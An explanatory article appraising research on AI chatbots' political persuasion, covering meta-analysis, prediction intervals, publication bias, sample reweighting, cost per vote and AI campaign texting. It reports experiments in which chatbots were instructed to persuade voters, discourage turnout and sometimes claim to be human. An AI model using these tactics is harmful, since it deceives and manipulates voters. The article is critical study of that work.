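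Cochran's *Q* tests whether the six estimates, taken together, differ by more than chance would explain. For each estimate, we take its distance from the weighted average, divide by its standard error and square the result, then add up the six results. If the true effects were identical, *Q* would average 5, one less than the number of estimates. Here it is 7.9, and chance alone would produce a value at least that high about one time in six. For the three estimates of candidate preference, *Q* is 41, compared with an average of about 2 from chance alone.

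### Why Americans moved less

Lin and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the smaller American effect. Americans had already heard a great deal about Trump, and to a lesser extent about Harris. The American election was between two parties, while the others had several. The American chatbots may also have sent a mixed message, because the researchers had told them to win over the other side's supporters and to discourage those same people from voting. The team didn't test these explanations and left them to future research.

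The third would be easy to test by giving the discouraging instruction to a random half of the chatbots in one country. Researchers could test the first by comparing a country's famous candidates with its obscure ones, such as those running for Congress.

Some of the gap may come from the topics. Half of the Americans discussed a candidate's personal characteristics, such as integrity, while the Canadians and Poles all discussed policy. The team's regression implies a difference between the chatbots of about 3.8 points in the American conversations about policy and 1.9 in those about character. It is fairer to compare the 3.8 points with Canada's 10.0, but most of the gap remains.

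An experiment in Massachusetts makes it unlikely that Americans are simply hard to persuade. Shortly before the 2024 election, Lin's team had chatbots argue for or against a ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs. Among the 193 people without strong views on it, the effects of the two chatbots differed by 22.7 points (95% confidence interval 17.0 to 28.5). This fits the idea that information has more effect when people haven't heard it before, and suggests that having only two options doesn't by itself make voters hard to persuade. But the support for both points is weak, because leaving out people with strong views raises the figure and the prompt was also different.

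The first version of the manuscript *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* covered only the American experiments. In the reports that *Nature* published alongside the article, one referee doubted that the findings would hold for other models and populations. The team had used few models and its own carefully written prompts, and had recruited people from online panels, who may be more open to a chatbot than most voters. In response, the researchers added experiments in Canada and Poland.

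In the new experiments, the researchers also assigned the model at random and found no significant differences in persuasiveness. They told the referee that their key results were robust to the choice of model, but the data don't support such a strong conclusion. In Canada, the estimated effect with DeepSeek's model was 0.4 points lower than with GPT, but the interval runs from 6.8 points lower to 6.0 points higher. GPT's effect was 11 points, so one model could be half as persuasive as the other without the experiment detecting it.

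The size of the effect could depend as much on the AI's prompt as on the country. Forbidding the AI to use facts and evidence cut the effect by 5.9 points in Canada and 7.7 in Poland, about the same as the difference in effect between Canada and the United States. Removing the researchers' advice on how to persuade made little difference in Poland (−1.8 points, interval −6.3 to 2.7).

Another referee found the gap between the countries stark, thought the research design might explain it, and asked why the team had picked these elections. The researchers answered that both elections took place soon after the first round of reviews, in countries that members of the team knew well. Those reasons are sensible, but they mean the three countries are not a random sample of democracies.

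All three experiments may also overstate what a campaign's chatbot would achieve. The researchers told the American participants that the AI was neutral and non-judgemental, then told them in the debriefing that it had been instructed to persuade them. A voter who knows that a chatbot works for a candidate will probably be more guarded. However, Nature Asia (2025) describes participants as aware that the AI would try to persuade them, which is hard to reconcile with how the researchers introduced it to the Americans.

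### Whether AI persuades better than people

The results vary just as much when researchers compare AI with human persuaders. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. In some debates, the persuader received basic information about the opponent, such as age and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that its opponent would agree with it more after the debate were 81% higher than with a human persuader (95% confidence interval 26% to 161%). Without the information, GPT-4's lead was too small to distinguish from zero.

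To find out whether personal information makes AI more persuasive, researchers have to directly compare the version that has it with the version that doesn't. One version's estimated effect can be statistically significant and the other's not, even when the two estimates are close together, so a difference in significance doesn't show that the information matters.

Later direct comparisons found little benefit from personalisation. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Personal information added only 0.4 points in the large *Science* study. In Poland, Lin's team told a chatbot not to personalise, and it was about as persuasive as the standard one. The evidence on interaction is more mixed, because conversations in the *Science* study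 were clearly more persuasive than single messages.

Researchers studying quiz players narrowed their headline claim after collecting more data. The first version of their paper, posted in May 2025, was titled *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*. The revision (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) is titled *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, and the results support the added "when". Persuaders tried to steer quiz players towards a right or a wrong answer, and the human persuaders earned money for succeeding. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more persuasive than the humans in both cases. DeepSeek v3, tested in a second experiment, was more persuasive only when arguing for wrong answers. The AI's advantage also shrank as the same people went through more rounds.

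The second experiment shows that a summary such as "AI is more persuasive than people who are paid to persuade" should specify the model and the task. If researchers had run only the first experiment, the summary would have seemed fair without those details.

Whether AI is "more persuasive than humans" also depends on which humans it is compared with, and under what constraints. Hackenburg's AI was more persuasive than professional canvassers, but no more persuasive than coached debaters when it had to write at their length and speed. Chen and colleagues found no AI advantage over videos made by people. The benchmark of frontier models published in March 2026 compared them with campaign material, and beating an advertisement is weak evidence that a model would beat a canvasser.

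The DeepMind studies had no human persuaders, but they show that effects vary even when one team runs all the studies. They covered public policy, finance and health in each country, and the model's influence varied by both subject and country. A developer who had tested the model only on British attitudes to public policy could have misjudged the risk of bad financial advice in India.

### The average effect and the next country

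A meta-analysis combines estimates from several studies. The simplest kind assumes that every study measures the same true effect, and weights each estimate by 1/(standard error)². For Lin's three elections, this gives an average difference between the chatbots of 4.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.2 to 4.8. The interval is narrow, but none of the three countries' estimates falls inside it. The average is close to the American figure only because the American experiment was the most precise.

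A random-effects meta-analysis allows the true effect to vary:

estimate for a country = *μ* + that country's real difference from *μ* + chance error

Here *μ* is the mean of the true effects, and their variance, written *τ*², is the between-study variance. It can be estimated in three steps:

1. Calculate the variance of the three estimates, which is 16.9.
2. Calculate the average of their squared standard errors, which is 1.5. This is how much variance chance error alone would produce.
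3. Subtract the second from the first. This leaves *τ*² = 15.3, so the true effects have a standard deviation of about 3.9 points.

Each estimate now gets a weight of 1/(standard error² + *τ*²). The weights are almost equal because *τ*² is much larger than any of the squared standard errors. The mean effect becomes 7.4 points, with a standard error of 2.4.

A confidence interval around 7.4 would describe the uncertainty about the mean. Someone planning for an election in Australia needs a prediction interval, which gives a range for the true effect in one new setting. For *k* studies, a common formula is:

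mean ± *t* × √(*τ*² + standard error of the mean²)

The multiplier *t* comes from Student's *t* distribution with *k* − 2 degrees of freedom. It would be close to 2 with many studies, but three studies leave only one degree of freedom, so *t* is 12.7. The interval is therefore 7.4 ± 12.7 × √(15.3 + 5.6), which runs from −51 to 66 points.

This interval is almost useless because it includes effects nobody seriously expects, such as chatbots in Australia driving voters 51 points away from the candidates they praise. It is so wide because three countries give a very poor estimate of how much countries vary, and the formula uses no other evidence. Some statisticians use *k* − 1 degrees of freedom instead, which reduces *t* to 4.3 and narrows the interval to −12 to 27 points. Even then, the Australian effect could be zero or nearly three times the Canadian one. A Bayesian analysis could narrow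 the range further by using earlier persuasion research to judge how large *τ* is likely to be, but the result would depend partly on that judgement.

Studying more countries would narrow the prediction interval, but only up to a point. With ten countries and the same mean and *τ*, the interval would run from about −2 to 17 points. With a hundred, it would run from about 0 to 15, even though the mean would be known to within a point. The remaining width reflects real differences between countries, and the only way to reduce it is to learn what causes them. If familiarity with the candidates explained most of the variation, a forecaster could use data on how well Australians know their candidates to narrow the prediction for Australia.

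The calculation also treats the countries as random draws from a bell-shaped distribution of effects, which these three were not.

### What the meta-analyses found

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling and colleagues, 2025) pooled 12 estimates from seven studies that directly compared messages from language models and from humans. The average difference was a Hedges' *g* of 0.02 in favour of the models, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.048 to 0.093. Hedges' *g* is a difference in standard deviations, so if attitudes have a standard deviation of 25 points, the models' average lead is half a point and the interval runs from about −1.2 to 2.3 points.

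On that scale, the AI's lead over canvassers in Hackenburg's study would be about 0.24, far above the top of the interval. The two results are still compatible, because the interval describes the average across studies. Hölbling and colleagues estimated that 76% of the variation between their estimates was due to real differences. If we treat the 12 estimates as equally precise, that implies a prediction interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.3. A new study could find a clear advantage for humans, a clear advantage for AI, or no difference and still fit the earlier evidence, so "AI and humans are equally persuasive" is a poor summary of it.

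The researchers looked for features that might explain the variation, including the model, the subject and whether people had a conversation or read a single message. None was statistically significant on its own. With so few studies, this is very weak evidence about which features matter. Studies of newer models may also be the ones that use conversations, in which case even a significant result couldn't show whether the model or the conversation was responsible.

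### Missing studies and inflated estimates

A meta-analysis can only pool the results that researchers report. If they publish significant findings and abandon the rest, the average will be too high.

Suppose a chatbot's true effect is 2 points, and many teams test it with about 110 people per group, which gives a standard error of about 2 points. An estimate would have to exceed roughly 3.9 points to be statistically significant. Only about 17% of the studies would reach significance, and their estimates would average 5 points, two and a half times the true effect, even if every team ran its study correctly and reported its result honestly. With 1,800 people per group, the standard error would be 0.5 points, about 98% of the studies would be significant, and the significant estimates would average very close to 2 points.

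When a small study reports a large effect, a larger study will probably find a smaller effect. This applies especially to the experiments on moral values described earlier, some of which compared only a few dozen people.

If small studies in a meta-analysis tend to report larger effects than big ones, the reason may be unpublished results, or it may be that small studies use more intensive treatments. Hölbling and colleagues found some evidence of this pattern using Egger's test (p = 0.018). They also used trim and fill, which estimates how many studies are missing from one side of the results, and it added none. Neither method is reliable with 12 estimates. The pooled result was similar when the team used only peer-reviewed studies, which suggests that preprints weren't distorting it, but this check can't account for experiments that nobody wrote up.

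Selective publication could also skew comparisons between AI and humans in either direction, because "AI beats humans" and "fears about AI persuasion are overblown" both make good headlines. In comparisons between a persuasive chat and a neutral one, it probably inflates the effect, since a chatbot that persuades nobody is a less exciting result.

Selection can also happen within a study, when researchers test many outcomes and emphasise the significant ones. A referee raised this concern about Lin's article. The team had preregistered its main tests, and in response it labelled the exploratory ones and adjusted for the number of tests. Almost all the results remained significant, but a comparison between strong supporters and strong opponents of legalising psychedelics was no longer significant, and the researchers removed a sentence speculating about it.

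Preregistration also makes missing studies easier to detect, because it leaves a public record of a planned experiment even if the results never appear. Researchers running multi-country projects can also commit in advance to reporting the results from every country. Results from three countries reported regardless of outcome are better evidence than results from ten countries that researchers chose to publish after seeing them.

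### Results that expire

Meta-analysis works best when the treatment stays the same. A dose of aspirin is the same in 2026 as it was in 1996, but AI chatbots have changed. *Is Artificial Intelligence More Persuasive than Humans?* (Huang and Wang, 2023) pooled experiments mostly from before ChatGPT and found that AI was about as persuasive as people overall. Many of the AI persuaders in those experiments followed scripts, and some participants only believed that an AI had written the message. We can learn from the result how older systems performed and how people react to the label "AI", but not how persuasive a current model is.

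Publication is slow enough that even the best new studies describe older models. Lin's team collected its American data between August and November 2024, and the article appeared in December 2025. In the *Science* study, one version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than an older version, a larger difference than the gap between the two chatbots in the American presidential experiment. Pooling many studies of old models gives a more precise estimate of how persuasive those models were, but doesn't measure how persuasive newer ones are.

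People change too, and voters who talk to chatbots every day may learn to distrust the chatbots' arguments or come to rely on them more. If a 2024 study and a 2027 study find different effects, the difference could therefore come from the model, the public or the issues of the day.

Researchers can separate improvements in AI from other differences between experiments by including an old model in each new experiment. Suppose a model moved people by 8 points in 2024. In 2027, the same model moves people by 11 points and a new one by 14. The new model is 3 points more persuasive than the old one with the same participants, and the other 3 points come from changes in people, issues or procedure, or from chance. Without the old model, all 6 points would look like progress in AI. The old model must remain available, which is easier to guarantee with models anyone can download than with commercial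 ones that developers retire.

Findings about what makes AI persuasive may stay accurate for longer than estimates of how persuasive it is. Forbidding the chatbot to use facts made it less persuasive in Canada, in Poland and in Costello's experiments on conspiracy theories, with different models and very different subjects. That agreement is more reassuring than another thousand participants in any one study would have been, although all three used similar instructions and shared some researchers.

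### When a single large study is enough

One sound experiment in one country can refute the claim that a short conversation with an AI never changes a voter's stated preference, because a single clear counterexample is enough. Lin's American experiment does this, even if the 2.9-point effect it found applies nowhere else.

A single study can also be enough when it covers the setting the decision concerns. A developer deciding whether to release a model can test that model with the prompts that worry it most, and doesn't need to know how other models perform. If the developer's limit is 5 points and the confidence interval runs from 9 to 12, the model has exceeded the limit in that test. A result below the limit is less conclusive, since a different prompt or subject might have produced a larger effect.

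For a broader claim, the number of settings a study covers matters more than the number of people in it. The *Science* study covered 707 issues, so including one on which people are unusually easy to persuade would barely change the average. But its nearly 77,000 participants were all British, so it can't show whether the effect is the same size in other countries.

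## From an effect per conversation to an effect on a population

Even an experiment on the right issue in the right country only gives an effect per conversation. A campaign that wants to know how many supporters it would gain needs several more numbers:

supporters gained = adults in the population × share reached × share who have a conversation × average effect on them × share of the effect left on election day

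Suppose a state has 4 million adults and a campaign reaches half of them. If 1% of those reached have a conversation with the AI, the conversation moves them by 10 percentage points, and half of that effect lasts until election day, the campaign gains 4,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.10 × 0.5 = 1,000 supporters, or one adult in 4,000. An estimate of the net effect also has to subtract the supporters that rival campaigns win back and account for what the same people would have heard otherwise.

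Because the numbers are multiplied, doubling the share of people who have a conversation increases the total effect as much as doubling the effect per conversation. The number of people reached usually varies most. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while very persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones.

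### Who took part

In a random sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection. Most AI persuasion experiments instead use an opt-in panel, a pool of people who have signed up to take surveys. Random assignment gives the right average effect for the panel members who took part, but the average for the population may differ.

The average effect in the population will differ from the average in the panel if the effect depends on something that is more common in the panel. Suppose a conversation moves young people by 12 points and old people by 4. In a panel that is 70% young, the average effect is 0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 4 = 9.6 points. In a population that is 30% young, it is 0.3 × 12 + 0.7 × 4 = 6.4 points.

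Researchers can correct this by reweighting the sample. Each young participant counts as 0.3/0.7 = 0.43 of a person and each old one as 0.7/0.3 = 2.33 people, which lowers the estimate to 6.4. The correction makes the estimate less precise, because in a sample of 1,000 the 300 old participants now carry 70% of the total weight. A common formula for the effective sample size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it gives 1,000²/1,762, so the weighted sample is about as informative as an unweighted sample of 570 people.

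In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, a technical fault made a campaign video against raising the minimum wage appear as a blank page, so the researchers had no human persuader to compare with their chatbots on that issue. They instead used an estimate from an earlier study, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), in which a similar video had raised opposition to the increase by 9.7 percentage points. After they reweighted the earlier participants to resemble the new ones on ten characteristics, the estimate fell to 5.9 points.

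The chatbots' effect was 13.6 points, so their lead over the video was 7.7 points with reweighting and 3.9 without. About half of the lead depends on the reweighting, which is surprising given that the two groups differed only slightly on the ten characteristics. The standard error also fell from 1.6 to 0.8 points, although reweighting usually makes an estimate less precise. The immigration result is more convincing because the same experiment included a working video, which raised support by 13.5 points, compared with 20.3 for the chatbots. Both groups in the reweighted comparison came from Prolific, so the reweighting made one set of Prolific users resemble another, not the American public.

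Weighting can't correct for a kind of person who is missing from the sample. Suppose a fifth of adults would willingly discuss politics with a chatbot, and a conversation would move them by 10 points and everyone else by 2. The average effect across all adults would be 3.6 points. An experiment that only willing people join will measure an effect of 10 points, and weighting by age, education and party won't change that, because the sample includes no unwilling people.

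The 10-point figure could be right for a campaign that sends out invitations, which only gets conversations with willing people, while 3.6 would be right for a government that wanted to know what would happen if every adult had the conversation. But even among willing people, those who chat for a fee on Prolific may differ from those who answer an unexpected text. Chen and colleagues compared transcripts and found that Prolific users were more willing to engage with the chatbot than people who had come from an advertisement on Meta's platforms.

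### From an advertisement to a conversation

Chen and colleagues built their study around the distinction that the political scientist John Zaller made in 1992 between receiving a message and accepting it. A voter has to receive a message before accepting it, but most experiments on AI persuasion measure only acceptance. This study measured both. It has since appeared in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science*, according to *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026).

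To measure acceptance, the team ran two survey experiments with 10,417 people on Prolific. In the first, some participants talked with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower college fees that state residents pay. Others watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case, or an unrelated video. The chatbot and the teacher each raised support for the policy by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points five weeks later. Half of the chatbots claimed to be human, which made no detectable difference.

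The second experiment compared a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with 30- to 60-second campaign advertisements on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. The chatbot again had no advantage, and the advertisements did slightly better on the five-point agreement scale.

To measure reception, the team paid for advertisements on Meta that invited people to talk to a chatbot. One version offered $1 to do so. Of the 8,253 people who saw that version, 102 sent the chatbot at least one message and 73 sent at least two. If we treat two messages as the minimum for a real conversation, 0.88% of the people who saw the advertisement had one.

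Chen and colleagues then imagined showing this advertisement to 130 million people, about half of American adults:

| Step | Figure | People |
|---|---|---|
| See the advertisement | | 130,000,000 |
| Have a conversation | 0.88% | 1,150,000 |
| Change position immediately | 13 points | 150,000 |
| Still changed after five weeks | 5 points | 57,000 |

The last row is 0.04% of the people who saw the advertisement. An effect of that size, spread across the whole country, would matter only in an extremely close election. In a state with 5 million adults, showing the advertisement to half of them would change about 1,100 people's positions.

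With only 73 conversations, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 1.1%, which gives a range of about 44,000 to 71,000. Other sources of uncertainty are harder to quantify. Chen and colleagues call the 57,000 "votes", but the experiment measured support for an immigration policy on college fees, and many people who change their minds about that policy will vote for the same candidate as before. The team also did not measure whether the people who came from Meta changed their minds. It assumed that they would respond like Prolific users, who engaged more. A university paid for the advertisement, and the team notes that people may be less willing to respond to other sponsors.

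Newer models would raise the total, but not by much. On immigration, the chatbots in the 2026 benchmark were about 1.5 times as persuasive as a campaign video, whereas Chen's only matched one. Multiplying 57,000 by 1.5 gives about 86,000, still less than 0.07% of the people reached. By comparison, the original chatbot would change about 650,000 minds if 10% of the people who saw the advertisement had a conversation with it.

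### Whether chatbots are cheaper than advertisements

The study's best-known result is that a chatbot can win a vote for $48 to $74, compared with $100 for conventional advertising. The chatbot figures divide the cost of a conversation by the 5-point effect:

- Prolific users cost $2.39 per conversation, which gives $48 per vote.
- The Meta advertisement with the $1 payment cost $2.64 per conversation, which gives $53.
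- The Meta advertisement without a payment cost $3.68 per conversation, which gives $74.

Both Meta figures count everyone who wrote at least one message. If we count only the 73 people who wrote at least two, the paid version costs about $73 per vote.

For conventional advertising, the team used YouTube videos that viewers can't skip, at $50 per thousand views. Because people in a survey pay more attention to a video than people waiting for another video to start, the team asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the survey effect would remain on YouTube. Their median answer was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%. The team chose 1%, so the effect became 5 × 0.01 = 0.05 percentage points and the cost became $0.05/0.0005 = $100 per vote.

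For chatbots, the team assumed that 100% of the effect would survive. The ranking depends entirely on this difference in treatment, as the same calculation with other percentages shows:

| Share of the survey effect that survives | Cost per vote, video advertisement | Cost per vote, cheapest chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 | $4,780 |
| 14% | $7 | $341 |
| 60% | $1.70 | $80 |
| 100% | $1 | $48 |

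The published comparison takes the advertisement's cost from the top row and the chatbot's from the bottom row. At the experts' median, the advertisement costs about $7 per vote, far less than the chatbot even if the chatbot keeps its whole effect. If the advertisement keeps more than about 2% of its effect, it costs less per vote than even the cheapest chatbot.

Chen and colleagues made this choice because field experiments on campaign persuasion often find effects close to zero, and experts tend to overestimate how persuasive messages are. It's also reasonable to think a chatbot would keep more of its effect outside the survey than a video, because someone who writes back is paying attention. But if the advertisement keeps 14% of its effect, the chatbot would have to be almost seven times *more* effective outside the survey than in it to cost the same.

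Two other choices affect the comparison. The price of $50 per thousand views came from campaign professionals describing the 2024 election, while Google's data gave a price of $2.70 to $8.10. At Google's prices, the advertisement costs $5 to $16 per vote even if only 1% of its effect survives. The cost could also be higher, because the 5-point effect after five weeks came from the three-minute video of the teacher, and a short advertisement may have a smaller lasting effect. The team did not measure how long the effects of its 30-to-60-second advertisements lasted.

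The conclusion about scale is better supported. Prolific has about 110,000 active American users, so paying all of them to have a conversation would change only about 5,500 positions. A month of YouTube advertising could reach an estimated 42 million people. If the ads had 1% of the survey effect, they would change 21,000 positions, and at 14% they would change 294,000.

### Campaign texts in 2026

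Campaigns have since found another way to start conversations, by having AI agents text voters. Marty Santalucia's firm Vector Political, which works for Democrats, told CBS News that it had sent over 3 million texts during the 2026 campaign, leading to more than 35,000 conversations. That is about 1.2% of the texts. The share of *people* who had a conversation could be higher, because a campaign may text the same person several times.

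Before Wisconsin's 2026 Supreme Court election, the group Defend Our Courts supported Chris Taylor by using an AI assistant from Convos to text voters it had identified as undecided. The group told Wisconsin Public Radio that more than 1.1 million people received texts and over 10,000 responded. That is about 0.9%, almost the same as the share who talked to the chatbot in Chen's Meta advertisement.

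Santalucia gave a higher figure in OPB's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (2026), saying that about 5–10% of people respond and 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts. The two accounts can both be right if most responses are a single message, such as a request to stop. By his figures, 0.5–2% of the people contacted exchange ten or more texts. All of these numbers come from groups that sell or use the technology, and nobody outside those groups has checked them.

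If each of Vector's 35,000 conversations had the 5-point effect that Chen and colleagues found after five weeks, 3 million texts would have changed about 1,750 people's positions. The Wisconsin campaign's 10,000 conversations would have changed about 500. Undecided voters may be easier to persuade, but even a 20-point effect would have changed only 2,000 positions in Wisconsin. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* reports that Taylor won by a large margin and that the texts helped her win. But a candidate who wins by a large margin would very probably have won without 10,000 text conversations, so her victory isn't evidence that the texts helped.

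These calculations leave out everyone who reads a text and doesn't answer. Even texts that don't involve AI can affect whether people vote. Northeastern Global News (2026) describes a national field experiment with such texts during the 2018 midterm elections. Katherine Haenschen, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that texts are effective but that the effects are "relatively small". A small effect on each of a million people could still add up to more than a large effect on each of 10,000. Texts could also put people off, and that effect would add up against the campaign in the same way.

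### What a field trial would need

Researchers have tested AI canvassers, but mostly on people who had agreed to take part in a study. In *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, Costello, Pennycook and colleagues had 1,108 American adults talk with an AI about either immigration or their taste in smartphones. The conversation about immigration reduced prejudice by 0.12 standard deviations. In *Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents*, Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested an agent designed for social media that tried to reduce prejudice against transgender people. There doesn't seem to be a published trial in which a campaign's AI contacted a random half of a voter list and researchers then measured the outcome for the whole list.

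A trial in Texas shows what measuring an effect on a population would involve. Scimex's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust* describes how Kousser and colleagues identified about 148,000 conservative voters around Houston who were likely to distrust elections. Roughly half of them, chosen at random, received videos, texts, television spots, online advertisements and postcards about how officials protect elections. The researchers measured turnout for everybody and trust for about 6,400 people who answered a survey. The campaign did not increase trust. The comparison included people who ignored the messages, so it estimates the effect of running the campaign, which is what a government planning one would want to know.

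Applying the same design to AI texts would be difficult because so few people reply. If 1.2% have a conversation and it moves them by 5 points, the average effect on everyone texted is 0.012 × 5 = 0.06 percentage points. For an outcome that half of people choose, such as voting for one of two candidates, the standard deviation is 50 points. By the sample size rule given earlier, the trial would need 16 × 50²/0.06², or about 11 million people in each group. A trial with 148,000 voters could detect an average effect of about 0.7 points, which is 12 times the expected effect.

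Assigning people at random after they reply would be much easier. The campaign would text everyone, then give a random half of those who reply the persuasive agent and the rest an agent that provides only the election date and polling place location. Detecting a 5-point effect takes 16 × 50²/5² = 1,600 people in each group. At a reply rate of 1.2%, the campaign would need to send about 270,000 texts. If only a tenth of those who reply also answer a later survey, it would need to send about 2.7 million, which is fewer than Vector has already sent.

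This design would measure the conversation's effect on people who actually answer campaign texts, but it would miss any effect of the first text on those who don't. American states record who voted but not whom they voted for, so researchers could study turnout with official records but would need a survey to study persuasion.

Field trials can also produce imprecise estimates. *A Digital Field Experiment Reveals Large Effects* studied an app that people used to encourage their friends to vote in the 2018 midterms. Among people whom the messages reached because of the random assignment, turnout rose by 8.3 percentage points, with an interval from 1.2 to 15.3. Because the messages came from friends and were about whether to vote, the result is weak evidence of whether an AI agent could change whom a stranger votes for.

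### Warnings and unwelcome messages

A campaign's AI agent may be less persuasive than the same model in an experiment because voters know which side it is on. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* tested how much such knowledge matters by warning some of its 3,208 participants that AI models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. Their attitudes changed 48% less than those of participants who were not warned (interval 37% to 60%).

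The size of the reduction is less certain than this interval suggests. When Orchinik and Rand pooled their results in points instead of percentages, warnings reduced the change by 2.1 points, about a quarter of the average change of 8.4 points without a warning. The two calculations presumably differ because they give the experiments different weights. The true reduction in persuasion could also be larger than either figure, because some of the 8.4 points may be regression to the mean, which a warning can't prevent.

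If a warning removes between a quarter and a half of the effect, Chen's 57,000 falls to about 29,000 to 43,000. A second version of the warning, which also told people which way the AI would argue, worked about as well as the general one. The warnings did not noticeably reduce trust in AI in general. Telling people only that they are talking to an AI seems to do much less, since Chen's chatbot was equally persuasive when it claimed to be human.

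Voters may also dislike the idea of AI outreach. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom to name a political issue that mattered to them. The participants then read about a campaign that disagreed with them and wanted to talk. At random, the description said that the other party to the conversation would be a human or an AI chatbot, and that the aim was to inform or to persuade. These are the differences that the AI made, on seven-point scales:

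| Outcome | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | 0.02 (−0.17 to 0.21) | −0.03 (−0.21 to 0.14) |
| Acceptability | −0.58 | −0.55 |
| Threat to freedom | +0.19 | +0.27 |
| Wish to avoid future contact from campaigns | +0.38 | +0.50 |
| Negative view of the organisation | +0.55 | +0.48 |

People found AI outreach less acceptable than human outreach but were no less willing to take part. This suggests that using an AI wouldn't reduce the share who have a conversation, at least at first. In the United Kingdom, people who usually avoid political conversations were relatively more open to the AI than others. People also found an explicit attempt to persuade less acceptable than an offer of information, and it made British participants slightly less willing to take part.

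Participants were answering questions about an imagined conversation. Their average willingness was close to the middle of the scale, but only about one text in a hundred leads to a real conversation, so stated willingness is a poor predictor of how many people will reply. Quotas made the participants resemble each country's population in age, gender and party, but they all came from Prolific and may be unusually comfortable with online conversations.

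The negative views matter because people who never reply could form them too. Suppose 3 million people each receive one text and 35,000 have a conversation, which wins 1,750 supporters. If the text annoys 0.1% of the others enough that they abandon the candidate, the campaign loses 2,965 supporters, more than it won. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch did not measure votes, so we don't know whether this happens. A trial that counted only the people who replied couldn't detect such a loss.

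### Other people and rival campaigns

So far, the calculation has considered each voter separately. When one person's treatment affects another person's outcome, researchers call this interference. Suppose researchers assign one member of every couple to a persuasive chatbot and the other to the control group. The chat moves the first person by 5 points, and a discussion over dinner moves the partner by 1. The trial will report an effect of 5 − 1 = 4 points, although the couple's attitudes moved by 6 points in total.

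The bias can go the other way. If a convert's enthusiasm irritates the partner, who moves 1 point in the opposite direction, the trial's estimate will be 6 points, although the couple's total change is only 4. Researchers can avoid the problem by assigning whole households or towns to the chatbot or to the control condition. Experiments on Prolific avoid most of the bias because the participants rarely know one another, but for the same reason they can't measure how far persuasion spreads.

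The effects of rival campaigns can cancel each other out. If one side has a million conversations and the other has 600,000, and each conversation has a 5-point effect, the first side gains 50,000 supporters and the second gains 30,000. The net gain is only 20,000, though the chatbots have changed many more minds. If both sides use chatbots equally well, the election result may barely change, but voters may still have come to believe many inaccurate claims from both.

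The two parties may not use AI equally. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reported in April that Republican strategists were using AI heavily, while many Democratic ones were wary of it. For texting, however, Vector, Defend Our Courts and Ace Parsi's campaign in West Virginia are all Democratic or aligned with the Democrats. The advantage could differ by kind of AI and by state. Competition also raises the price of reaching people, and Chen and colleagues note that advertising becomes more expensive as an election approaches.

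An AI conversation may also replace something else that would have persuaded the same person. In Hackenburg's study of professional canvassers, the AI moved people by 12.8 points compared with a neutral chat, but by only 5.9 points compared with a canvasser. A campaign that replaces its canvassers with chatbots and holds the same number of conversations gains the 5.9 points. If half of the people who talk to the chatbot would otherwise have talked to a canvasser, the average gain is 0.5 × 12.8 + 0.5 × 5.9 = 9.4 points. For a voter who asks ChatGPT about a candidate instead of reading a newspaper, the relevant comparison is with the newspaper, which could have been more or less persuasive than ChatGPT.

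### Repeated conversations

A single conversation loses most of its effect within months, but many people use chatbots every day. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, observe that academics and pundits generally accept two things about partisan media, that the effect of one exposure fades quickly and that the effects of many exposures add up. If both were true of chatbots, a simple formula would give the level at which the total settles:

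total effect = effect of each conversation/(1 − share of the effect that remains when the next one starts)

Suppose someone has a conversation every week that moves them by 2 points, and half of the accumulated effect fades between conversations. The total settles at 2/(1 − 0.5) = 4 points. If a chatbot they use daily instead moves them by 0.1 points a day, the total settles at 1 point if 90% of the effect survives each day, but at 10 points if 99% survives. No short experiment could tell the 90% and 99% cases apart, because the effects would be almost identical after one day.

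The formula also assumes that the fiftieth conversation works as well as the first, which may not hold. Vote Forward, whose volunteers write letters encouraging people to vote, reports in its *2025 Results* that the letters worked best when the contact felt new and that repeated outreach appeared to lose effectiveness. The letters were about turnout and did not involve AI, but voters could tire of a chatbot in the same way.

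Repetition can even reverse an effect. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes a study that repeatedly showed 845 people messages about climate change. People who viewed scientific authority favourably became more likely to support measures against climate change. The others found the messages increasingly exhausting and became less likely to support such measures. If a chatbot had this effect on voters, repeated use could push their views further apart while the average view stayed the same.

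### Influence through platforms and defaults

Some critics think that adding up individual effects misses the most important kind of influence, which comes from a chatbot's defaults. The company that runs the chatbot decides which sources it cites, whether it remembers a user's politics and whether it will recommend a candidate. These defaults affect millions of people who never receive an obviously persuasive message. A trial that asks a chatbot to argue for a policy doesn't test the effect of these defaults.

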